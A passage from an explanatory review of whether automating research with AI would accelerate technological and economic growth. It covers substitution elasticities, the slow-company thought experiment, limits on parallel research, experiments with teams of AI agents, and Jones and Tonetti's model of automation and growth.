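They chose, rather than estimated, an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between hardware and software (ρ = −0.2), so that the model would roughly reproduce actual growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between cognitive and manual work.

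Despite the bottleneck, they expect economic growth to become about ten times faster. In their model, once AI can do all cognitive work, the economy grows as fast as its scarce input, computing power, which has been growing by 20% to 30% a year while world output grows by 2% to 3%. But Kording and Marinescu treat physical inputs as barely growing compared with AI. The two sectors are complements in both models, so the opposite forecasts come mainly from different assumptions about how fast the scarce input grows.

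The faster forecast has a weakness when applied to research, because the framework counts computers and all other machines as a single stock of hardware, so a new data centre can make up for a missing laboratory. That may be tolerable for a whole economy, but a biologist short of incubators can't use chips instead. Even Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which considers how AI and robots could expand industry very quickly, accepts that some technologies may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments.

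### The slow company

If a laboratory's scientists suddenly thought fifty times more slowly, its research would presumably suffer badly. It would then be a strange coincidence if faster thinking hardly helped. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2025) develops this point in a thought experiment about three imaginary AI companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
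|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Today's median | Today's mix | World's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people. The number of chips varies only to keep total computing equal, so thinking is the only difference between the companies.

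Greenblatt and colleagues guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large on paper, so they expect it to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Twenty times is the top of the range given by the five AI researchers Forethought interviewed about a 900-fold rise in thinking.

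The formula for complements shows where a sceptic can disagree. If we measure thinking as staff multiplied by time, SlowCorp has 1/250 as much as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. If thinking and computing have equal weights and we ignore differences in ability, the formula gives the following effects.

| ρ | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 times | 50 times |
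| −0.2 | 33 times | 12 times |
| −0.4 | 57 times | 5 times |
| −1 | 126 times | 2 times |

Losing thinking is very harmful in every row, so a reader can agree that SlowCorp would struggle without accepting a high value of ρ. A stronger bottleneck makes SlowCorp lose more and AutomatedCorp gain less. Greenblatt and colleagues anticipate this with a wheat farm, where a hundred times less water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times more would barely improve it. Today's companies may be in the same position because they already divide their budgets between chips and staff so that neither is badly short.

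They doubt that this matters much. Companies can't hire people who think much faster, so their mix of staff and chips isn't ideal. The computing power used in AI research has also grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, without the field running into a hard limit on either input. If both inputs were useful only within a narrow range of ratios, AI research should have left that range long ago. A commenter replied that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number did not grow in the same way.

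Greenblatt and colleagues also imagine aliens who have as many chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers only match our median ones. An alien sceptic could argue that faster thinking would add little because computing power is the bottleneck. Human companies show that the sceptic would be wrong. We should hesitate to make the same argument unless we know something about our own position that the aliens don't know about theirs.

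Human researchers already complain of waiting for chips, while the slow aliens would have more chips than they could write experiments for. This suggests that we are closer than the aliens to the point where computing limits research more than thinking does, but it doesn't show that more thinking is already nearly useless.

Other asymmetries could also make the thought experiment misleading:

- A week is an awkwardly short time for people to get anything started, so SlowCorp may seem worse than it should.
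- SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mostly improves its average ones. A few brilliant people may matter more than many.
- Extra staff get in each other's way. Greenblatt and colleagues allow for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while raising AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold.
- At some point researchers will have found nearly the best possible experiments, and more thought will add little. Nobody knows how far away that point is.

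The most convincing objection in the comments is that a field adapts to the number of chips it has per researcher. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and today's methods give one person no sensible way to use so many. A field that had always had that ratio would have developed differently, with training runs that finish in a day and far more automatic testing. SlowCorp would then still be slower than a real company, but by less than if it had to use our methods. So part of the imagined slowdown comes from a sudden change in the ratio rather than from the ratio itself. AutomatedCorp would face a sudden change too, but it would have decades of thinking time to adapt.

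Outside AI research the comparison weakens further. Greenblatt and colleagues ask readers to ignore that AutomatedCorp seems to have 50 years to run its computers, because a real company could use more chips at once instead. That difference can't be ignored in biology, where researchers who experienced 50 years of thinking in one calendar year would still see their mice age by only one year. Even with extremely careful preparation for each result, they could not get many more results in sequence.

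### Borrowed hands

An AI without a body can still get experiments done by hiring people, sending instructions and samples to laboratories that run tests for a fee, or guiding a technician by camera and headset. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will first move into running experiments, perhaps managed by AI scientists, and that robots will take over later.

This could considerably increase the supply of manual labor. Suppose scientists now spend a quarter of their hours on manual work. If AI did the rest of their work, the same people could do four times as much manual work, provided they had enough benches and instruments. Laboratories could also recruit from outside, and chip plants already train entry-level technicians within weeks. Difficult techniques take much longer to learn, but an AI that watched every step could correct beginners as they worked.

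Hands are therefore probably easier to add than most other physical inputs. Specialised instruments take longer to build, and some experiments, such as those that require growing cell cultures, take the same time whoever runs them. Much of the supposed disadvantage of having no body is a shortage of equipment and time, which human researchers have always faced. With AI researchers, the same shortages would hold up much more thinking.

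A body gives a researcher direct contact with the experiment. A chemist at the bench may notice that a solution is the wrong colour or that a seal feels loose, while a remote AI learns only what instruments, cameras and technicians pass on. Robots may not soon close that gap. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands it describes have 17 and 94 sensors. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science*, Lee, the founder of the laboratory-robotics company Medra, argues that AI has to be able to act physically before it can really do science. That seems too strong as long as people can do the physical work for it, but the concern is fair for work that depends on touch.

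Abundant thinking could also make each experiment more valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most useful ones and analysing the data. AI researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They might be better at this than the best people, since one AI could be an expert in many fields and carry ideas between them.

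Technology as a whole can speed up even if some fields don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if medicine and high-energy particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could provide a century's worth of progress in a decade. They add in a footnote that average progress across fields doesn't translate directly into economic productivity, because a sector may shrink as it becomes more productive. A high average would also do little for patients waiting for a drug if medicine stood still.

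### A thousand times the thinking

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that laboratories and equipment will hold research back, and they estimate by how much. Their full formula puts the research effort from thinking (C) and physical inputs (P) into an idea production function:

growth rate = α × (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and −2.4 for ideas getting harder to find as technology (A) advances.

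With P fixed, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 126. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, technology at first advances only 38 times as fast (126^0.75), and the pace then falls unless research effort keeps growing.

By the same formula, making progress ten times as fast at the start takes about 80 times as much thinking. If research needed no physical inputs, 21.5 times as much would be enough. Fixed laboratories therefore raise the required thinking by a factor of 3.73, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider manageable.

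Keeping up the tenfold pace for a decade is harder. They calculate that research effort would have to reach about 620 times today's level by the end. With P fixed, that takes 620^(1/0.7), or roughly 9,800, times as much thinking. But even in their conservative scenario, AI research labour grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of human researchers. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

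The formula has no ceiling because it is the Cobb-Douglas case, with ρ at 0. If ρ is −0.4 and the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3, a thousandfold rise in thinking raises research effort to

[0.3 + 0.7 × 1,000^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) = 14.4.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ. "Pace" means how much faster technology advances at first, after allowing for duplication.

| ρ | Effort, thinking × 1,000 | Pace, thinking × 1,000 | Effort, unlimited thinking | Pace, unlimited thinking |
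|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 38 | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 41 | 16 | 411 | 91 |
| −0.4 | 14 | 7.4 | 20 | 9.6 |
| −1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

At ρ = −0.4, even unlimited thinking falls just short of a tenfold pace, and the pace would drop as ideas got harder to find. Without more physical inputs, research effort can't rise above 20 times today's level, but a decade at the tenfold pace needs 620 times. Physical inputs would therefore have to grow about thirtyfold in ten years, or 40% a year. The ten-million-fold growth in AI labour would make almost no difference.

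A small change in ρ, which nobody knows well, would therefore change the conclusion. A ρ of −0.4 is within the range that the study of US research capital and patents found, and all such estimates come from far smaller changes in inputs than those considered here. But holding physical inputs fixed for a decade is a harsh assumption if AI makes research much more profitable, since companies would then build more laboratories.

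The weight of 0.7 is also too high for an AI without hands, because it includes pay for manual work. If manual work made up half of that pay, thinking would have a weight of 0.35. A thousandfold increase in thinking would then multiply research effort by 11 at ρ = 0 and by 2.7 at ρ = −0.4. Lacking a body could therefore matter as much as the choice of ρ, until people or robots supplied the manual work.

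### One technology at a time

We can't use a single formula for all research to predict whether AI would soon build a particular machine. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) proposes asking that question directly. It responds to predictions like Ajeya Cotra's that a vast population of superhuman AIs would develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. People who debate such predictions have thought hard about how capable the AIs might be, but much less about how difficult the technologies are to develop.

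The proposal has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State what AI is available: how many AI workers there are, how capable and fast they are, and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

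Researchers would then vary the assumptions in the second step and see how the answer changes. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

Similar engineering studies have sometimes worked well without AI. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described worldwide communication by satellite about 19 years before it existed. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

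Epoch AI argues that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do is useful even if nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs could not, people would at least know which extra abilities the smarter ones would need.

The third step is the difficult one. Tsiolkovsky showed that a rocket could reach space, but his equation couldn't be used to predict that it would take 41 years. Epoch AI itself describes this kind of work as better for finding a plausible route than for predicting a date. To estimate the time, researchers would also have to list the experiments along the route, how long each takes and which must wait for the results of others. Many of those experiments will be unknown until somebody has done the earlier ones.

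The method should therefore work best for technologies that resemble existing ones. For a new drug against lung scarring, researchers could compare how long a million expert AIs would take with only computers, with contract laboratories, and with their own robots. If the final trial still required a year of treatment, the AIs would have to wait for it in all three cases. Differences in the rest of the schedule would show how much time the laboratories and robots save.

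## How many researchers can usefully work at once?

Even if every researcher had a laboratory, adding researchers would eventually stop speeding up the work. Some steps can't start until earlier ones have produced results, and researchers who work at the same time often repeat each other's work.

Suppose a project needs twenty experiments that each take a month. Ten are independent, and the other ten form a chain in which each depends on the result of the one before. The project takes twenty months with one bench and ten with two. It still takes ten with a thousand, because only faster experiments or a plan with fewer dependent steps would shorten the chain. In chip-making, the time this chain takes includes the months that wafers spend in the plant.

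Suppose a field has 100 equally promising projects, and 100 researchers each pick one at random. On average, they start only 63 of the projects, and the other 37 researchers duplicate work. A thousand researchers would start nearly all 100, so ten times as many people would cover only 1.6 times as many projects. Scientists reduce this overlap by talking to each other, but they often learn of a rival's project only after it has produced results.

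### A ceiling that can move

Two robot factories make twice as many robots as one. Two research teams that do the same work produce only one new design, and a second copy of it is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds a model on this difference. Effective research is the smaller of two quantities:

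effective research = min(research inputs, the inputs that current methods can use in parallel).

He calls those methods parallelization technology. They include anything that helps researchers divide a problem, coordinate their work and put the results back together.

His example is a team trying to make a robot factory produce each robot faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. But if they had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and a larger team would become useful. The limit on useful team size at any moment is therefore not a permanent physical limit.

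AI researchers could not run every possible experiment at once, however many chips they had. Trammell argues that a model with ten trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and that a device big enough to store them all would be too large for light to cross within the age of the universe. But nobody was proposing to try every setting, and the harder question is how many sensible experiments researchers could choose before seeing any results.

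### How the usual models treat extra researchers

Most growth models allow for duplicated work but have no such ceiling. They raise research effort to a power λ between 0 and 1, such as the 0.75 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, so each doubling of researchers makes progress 2^λ times as fast, however many there are already. Whitfill and Wu call this a parallelization penalty. A λ of 0.4 would be a strong penalty.

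The table shows how much faster progress becomes if equipment grows along with the number of researchers. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that current methods can use at most 100 times as many researchers as today.

| λ | Gain from each doubling | Researchers × 1,000 | Researchers × 1,000,000 | Either, with a ceiling at × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
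| 0.75 | 68% | 178 | about 32,000 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 32% | 16 | 251 | 6.3 |

The choice of λ alone can reduce the effect of a thousandfold increase in researchers from 178 times to 16 times. The ceiling matters more as the number of researchers grows, because without one, enough researchers could reach any speed, even with a λ of 0.4.

### Three cases

Tadepalli compares the software loop, in which better algorithms supply more AI researchers, to population growth. Trammell asks whether the methods for organising this population can keep up, and he distinguishes three cases:

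- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual forecast stands.
- If it improves more slowly than inputs grow, but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still explodes, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

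*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) contains a formula that can put numbers on these cases, although the paper uses it for a different question. It supposes that a growing share of AI researchers leaves AI development for other work, such as safety. A researcher who only repeats a colleague's results adds no more than one who has left, so the same mathematics applies:

1. In the idea production function, the growth rate is proportional to N^λ × A^(−β), where N is now the number of researchers who can usefully work and A is the efficiency of AI.
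2. Let N grow in proportion to A^u. If every AI researcher is useful, u is 1, because AI that is twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers.
3. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λu − β). It keeps rising only if u is greater than β/λ.

β/λ is the same as 1/r, where r is the return to research in the earlier model of the software loop. At the paper's central values, 1/r is 0.72.

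| u | Useful researchers when AI is 10 times as efficient | When it is 1,000 times as efficient | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times today's | 1,000 times | Explodes |
| 0.85 | 7.1 times | 355 times | Explodes more slowly |
| 0.72 | 5.3 times | about 146 times | Grows at a steady rate |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | Grows ever more slowly |

If a constant share of research were wasted, an explosion would be delayed but not prevented, even if half of all AI researchers always duplicated the other half's work. To prevent an explosion, the wasted share has to keep growing, reaching about 85% by the time AI is a thousand times as efficient.

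The threshold depends on r, which is uncertain. Under Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the useful number of researchers would have to grow more than 3.4-fold for each tenfold efficiency gain in language models, and more than 6.2-fold in computer vision.

Nobody has measured u, and history is little help in estimating it. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that progress was limited more by a lack of researchers than by how many could usefully work at once. If so, we can learn from past growth rates how progress responds to researchers when there are too few of them, but almost nothing about what happens when there are too many. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish that one would happen.

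### Experiments with up to 100 agents

AI agents make it possible to run experiments on research team size that would be far too expensive with people. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment, reported in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 hours to work on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing a formal mathematical proof. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

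When the agents worked alone, the first 20 brought 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 brought. The reason is mostly statistical. If individual scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N),

which grows extremely slowly. More exactly, the best of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

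Working together helped, but teams could get too large. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on average, while ten agents that shared a forum scored 79.0. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, the score fell when a single team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The ten teams also beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof, the teams scored 54.8 out of 100 and the separate agents scored 19.0.

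Agents in a team copy each other, which spreads good ideas but also draws everyone towards one solution. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think this is why large teams do badly. The forum's design may also contribute, since its index listed only the newest and unread posts in teams of 64 and 100. The study also included only one to five teams of each large size. The peak somewhere below 100 agents may therefore be specific to this model and forum. Dividing 100 agents into ten teams, a simple parallelization technology, increased what they achieved.

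Time was not the main constraint in these tasks. On the network task, doubling a single agent's working time from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours used the same total agent time and gained 5.4 points.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that long runs stall partly because agents make smaller and smaller changes as they accumulate a history of attempts. On a programming contest problem, a stalled team of four agents gained only 1.4% from another 30 attempts per agent. When the researchers erased everything except the best solution and restarted from there, the team gained 9.2%, at little more than half the cost.

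The most useful experiment on how the number of researchers affects speed is *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents taught robots to do delicate tasks. Each agent had its own robot, so equipment grew along with the number of researchers. Going from one agent-robot pair to eight cut the time to master one task from about five hours to two, and another from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Every team had to reach the same standard, so ideas getting harder to find did not distort the comparison. Eight times the agents and robots made the work 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. In larger teams, the agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work, and the robots were idle more of the time.

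*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports a better result for a very small team. Two agents, each with its own test environment, took 9.2 hours to reach the toast-making score that a single agent reached in 14.2, which implies a λ of roughly 0.6. These figures are rough and come from a few tasks and at most eight agents. Extending them to a thousandfold increase would assume that there is no ceiling further up, which Trammell disputes.

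### Why agents repeat each other's work

In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried to improve the training of a small language model without seeing each other's results. Five found the same first improvement. Those that got further went in different directions, which avoided duplication but produced incompatible programs whose results were harder to combine.

Sharing notes only partly prevents duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that tested the same fix to a piece of software within about two minutes of each other, before either could see the other's result. One then posted a note claiming that line of work, but they overlapped again. The claim could help only if the other agent happened to reread the right note.

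Better ways of dividing the work can make a larger difference. Trammell's example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of $20,000. According to slides from UT Austin, all 16 agents hit the same bug when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, and their fixes conflicted. The remedy was to let an existing compiler handle most of the files and give each agent a different portion of the rest, so that the agents met different bugs and could work in parallel again. But this depended on having a finished compiler to compare with, and frontier research rarely has the answer available in advance.

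There is no single best way to organise a team either. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work, the others had to wait for it, and on three tasks these teams did worse than agents working alone. In all seven comparisons in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles and shared experience wrote faster code than agents that only shared experience. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation, and found that coordination poorly suited to the task makes results worse.

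### Advantages and weaknesses of copies

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, whereas a human recruit needs years of education and some time to settle in. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off jump in the number of researchers who can work together. If the number of AI researchers kept growing, it could still reach the new limit, though perhaps not for a long time.

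AIs can also think faster, which shortens work that must be done in sequence rather than adding more researchers in parallel. With a λ of 0.4, having fifty times as many researchers helps only as much as thinking 4.8 times as fast. Speed is therefore more valuable than an equal increase in numbers, though faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Even in a training run, some calculations must be done in order, and Trammell notes that more chips do not shorten that sequence, although faster chips would.

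Better judgement can also speed up progress, even when adding more researchers no longer helps. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments, an ability that researchers call taste, and puts its estimate of how fast taste improves into a forecasting model. This raised the share of simulations in which better taste alone made AI progress accelerate from 51% to 88%. The result assumes that the recent trend in taste continues.

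The main weakness of copies is that they make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If errors have a correlation of c, averaging N forecasts is worth as much as averaging

N / [1 + (N − 1)c]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, even a million forecasters are worth only 1.3 independent ones, while at 0.2 they are worth five. These were different models from rival companies, and copies of one model are probably more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may get worse as AI improves.

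Research differs from averaging forecasts because it can be enough for one person in a thousand to be right, if a test can identify the right answer. But a test can only identify ideas that someone has had. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and none came up with a fundamentally new method.

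Developers can try to make the copies differ. When Anthropic had nine copies of Claude work on an AI safety problem, it gave each a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point so that they wouldn't all pursue the same idea. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixing different kinds of agents delays the point at which adding more stops helping, though only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably improved the results. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains. For now, he thinks their similarity severely limits them, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

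### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers compete to train as efficiently as possible. The experimenters would look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. They would then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moves.

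Wang and colleagues have done much of the first part, using 100 agents and different tasks. The second part matters more for forecasting because it would show how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell's three cases differ on that speed. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with successive generations of models and tools, and with far more than 100 agents.

In the paper behind his article, Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If each helps only in combination with earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence. Prime Intellect's runs on a version of the same problem contain examples of such dependence. One model broke its own record by returning to a setting it had already tried, which had become useful after other changes. Another found that a new technique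 made two parts of its previous record unnecessary. A third, Claude Fable 5, found pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. A thousand agents that each tested one change to the original program would have missed all of these improvements.

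## Do bottlenecks last as automation spreads through the economy?

A ceiling on progress holds only while some essential tasks stay scarce. The earlier examples compare progress before and after a single jump in AI, with a fixed set of tasks left to people. Over decades, machines take over more of those tasks, and the ceiling rises each time. Whether bottlenecks last therefore depends mostly on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks, and on whether there are some they never take over.

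### How a ceiling rises

Suppose machines can do their own tasks without limit, and a fixed workforce does the rest, a share h of all tasks. By the formula from Tadepalli's model of AI research, written with σ instead of ρ, the ceiling is proportional to

h^(−1/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5, halving h quadruples the ceiling. If h shrinks by x% a year, the ceiling rises by roughly x/(1 − σ)% a year.

| Human tasks halve every | Yearly rise in the ceiling, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
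|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 16 years | 6.4% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| 4 years | 28% | 41% | 78% |

The first row uses roughly the pace of automation that Jones and Tonetti measured in US private business since 1950, and the second uses roughly the pace in the computer industry. At σ = 0.3, automating ten times faster raises growth from 2.5% to 28% a year. Raising σ to 0.7 at the slowest pace increases growth to only 5.9%. Over decades, the speed of automation can matter more than σ, which has been the focus of most of the debate.

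### Seventy years of automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the US economy, a machine or a person can do a given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines and people are therefore perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3.

How much past growth came from automation depends on what one counts. When a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti express this as

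productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income × machines' lead),

where the baseline covers improvements in people and everything else, and the lead is how much faster machines improve than people. Productivity growth here means growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. For US private business from 1950 to 2023 it was 1.2% a year. The baseline was about −0.1%, machines received 35% of income, and their lead was at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

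Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Because the tasks are complements, the machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%, and at least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared. If machines stop taking over tasks in 1987 instead, the loss is smaller, partly because it has less time to build up. It is 57% in car-making, 50% in retail and 20% in the computer industry.

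This result partly supports both sides of the bottleneck debate. Improving machines at a fixed set of tasks would have achieved little, which is consistent with the ceilings. But the economy never levelled off at a ceiling, because machines kept taking over more tasks.

The 87% depends heavily on an estimate of how fast machines took over tasks. Nobody has records of how many tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an earlier version of the paper (January 2026), they called this step the key "weak link" in their results. If automation was only half as fast as estimated, the machines' lead could have been as small as 0.1 percentage points, and automation would explain almost none of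 the growth.

The loss also depends on the choice of σ. It is at least 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, so in the second case productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Automation probably was a large part of past growth, but the exact share is unknown.

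### Perfect AI for every office job

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti calculate how high output could go if AI did all cognitive work, a third of the economy, perfectly and for free while nothing else changed. At σ = 0.5, output would be at most 1.5 times its current level. At σ = 0.3, it would rise by only 18%, by their figure, and at σ = 0.75 it would be 3.4 times as high. Software alone is about 2% of the economy, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output at σ = 0.5 and less at σ = 0.3.

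Charles Jones's journal article, as reported by Conversable Economist, includes a similar calculation in which output rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all economic inputs. That fits a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.3, the same formula gives a 35% rise.

Assuming that nothing else changes understates these gains, because the office workers would be free to do other work. If they all moved to the tasks that still need people, and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48% instead of 18%. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes years, so 18% is a better estimate of the initial gain and 48% of what might follow.

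### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation continues. Research uses part of the economy's output, so automating the production of goods also automates the production of ideas. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on research, a loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

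In the slow case, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the historical pace, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the fast case, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth accelerates until the model is no longer realistic.

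Growth in the fast case starts at 4.2% a year, twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe the present economy. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture.

Jones and Tonetti also model three outcomes for the last few tasks: machines eventually do everything, machines approach that point without reaching it, or people keep 3% of the tasks forever. Their examples of tasks that people could keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. If people keep 3% of the tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

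Even with a permanent bottleneck, output could grow a great deal before reaching its limit. At σ = 0.3, their model implies that the same workforce could produce about 18 times as much as today if machines became unlimited and took over all but 3% of tasks. In the slow case, nobody could use the next 75 years of income statistics to tell which of the three endings was coming.

### The condition for an explosion

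Whether growth in the model eventually explodes depends on a single number, Φ:

Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)] × [θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s)].

The first bracket is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually grows when research spending grows by 1%. Jones and Tonetti set it at one third, because ideas get harder to find. In the second bracket, θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. θ_L is 0.5 in both cases, while θ_K is 4.13 in the slow case and 9.96 in the fast one. The machines' share of income, s, settles at about 36%. Dividing s by 1 − s allows for the extra output used to buy more machines.

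Φ is then the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. Part of that extra output pays for more research, which raises output again. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the effect fades. If Φ is above 1, each round adds more, and growth explodes.

In the fast case Φ is 2.06. In the slow case it is 0.95, just short of the threshold, so a population growing 1% a year could eventually support income growth of 0.95/0.05, or 19%, a year. But growth approaches that rate so slowly that it is still only 2.5% in 2075.

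A value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to tell whether there would be an explosion. The January version had only one case, based on historical patterns, and its value was above 1. Its forecast for 2060 was still similar, with output 19% higher than under constant growth instead of 13%, so an economy can be on course for an explosion and show little sign of it for forty years.

Jones and Tonetti revised the paper again in May 2026. According to a July post on the blog Bayesian Investor, the new version has a σ of 0.2, and growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040. Slides that Charles Jones presented in May also show 13%, with slightly faster growth than before in the slow case. Jones concludes in the slides that growth could explode, "but slowly".

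### What critics think the model leaves out

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) doubts that the model will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth quickly. Coey says a growth economist would have recognised all the model's building blocks ten years ago, and lists several things it omits.

One objection is that inventors can aim at bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion, but in reality, automating a task that holds up everything else is especially profitable. The objection is fair, but inventors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical pace of automation already includes their efforts. For bottlenecks to be automated faster than in the past, AI would have to make them easier to target, not just profitable.

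Coey also asks why the difficulty of finding ideas should stay the same once AI helps find them. Jones and Tonetti set φ, which measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones, at −2. If AI raised φ to −1, Φ in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Nobody has yet measured such a change in φ.
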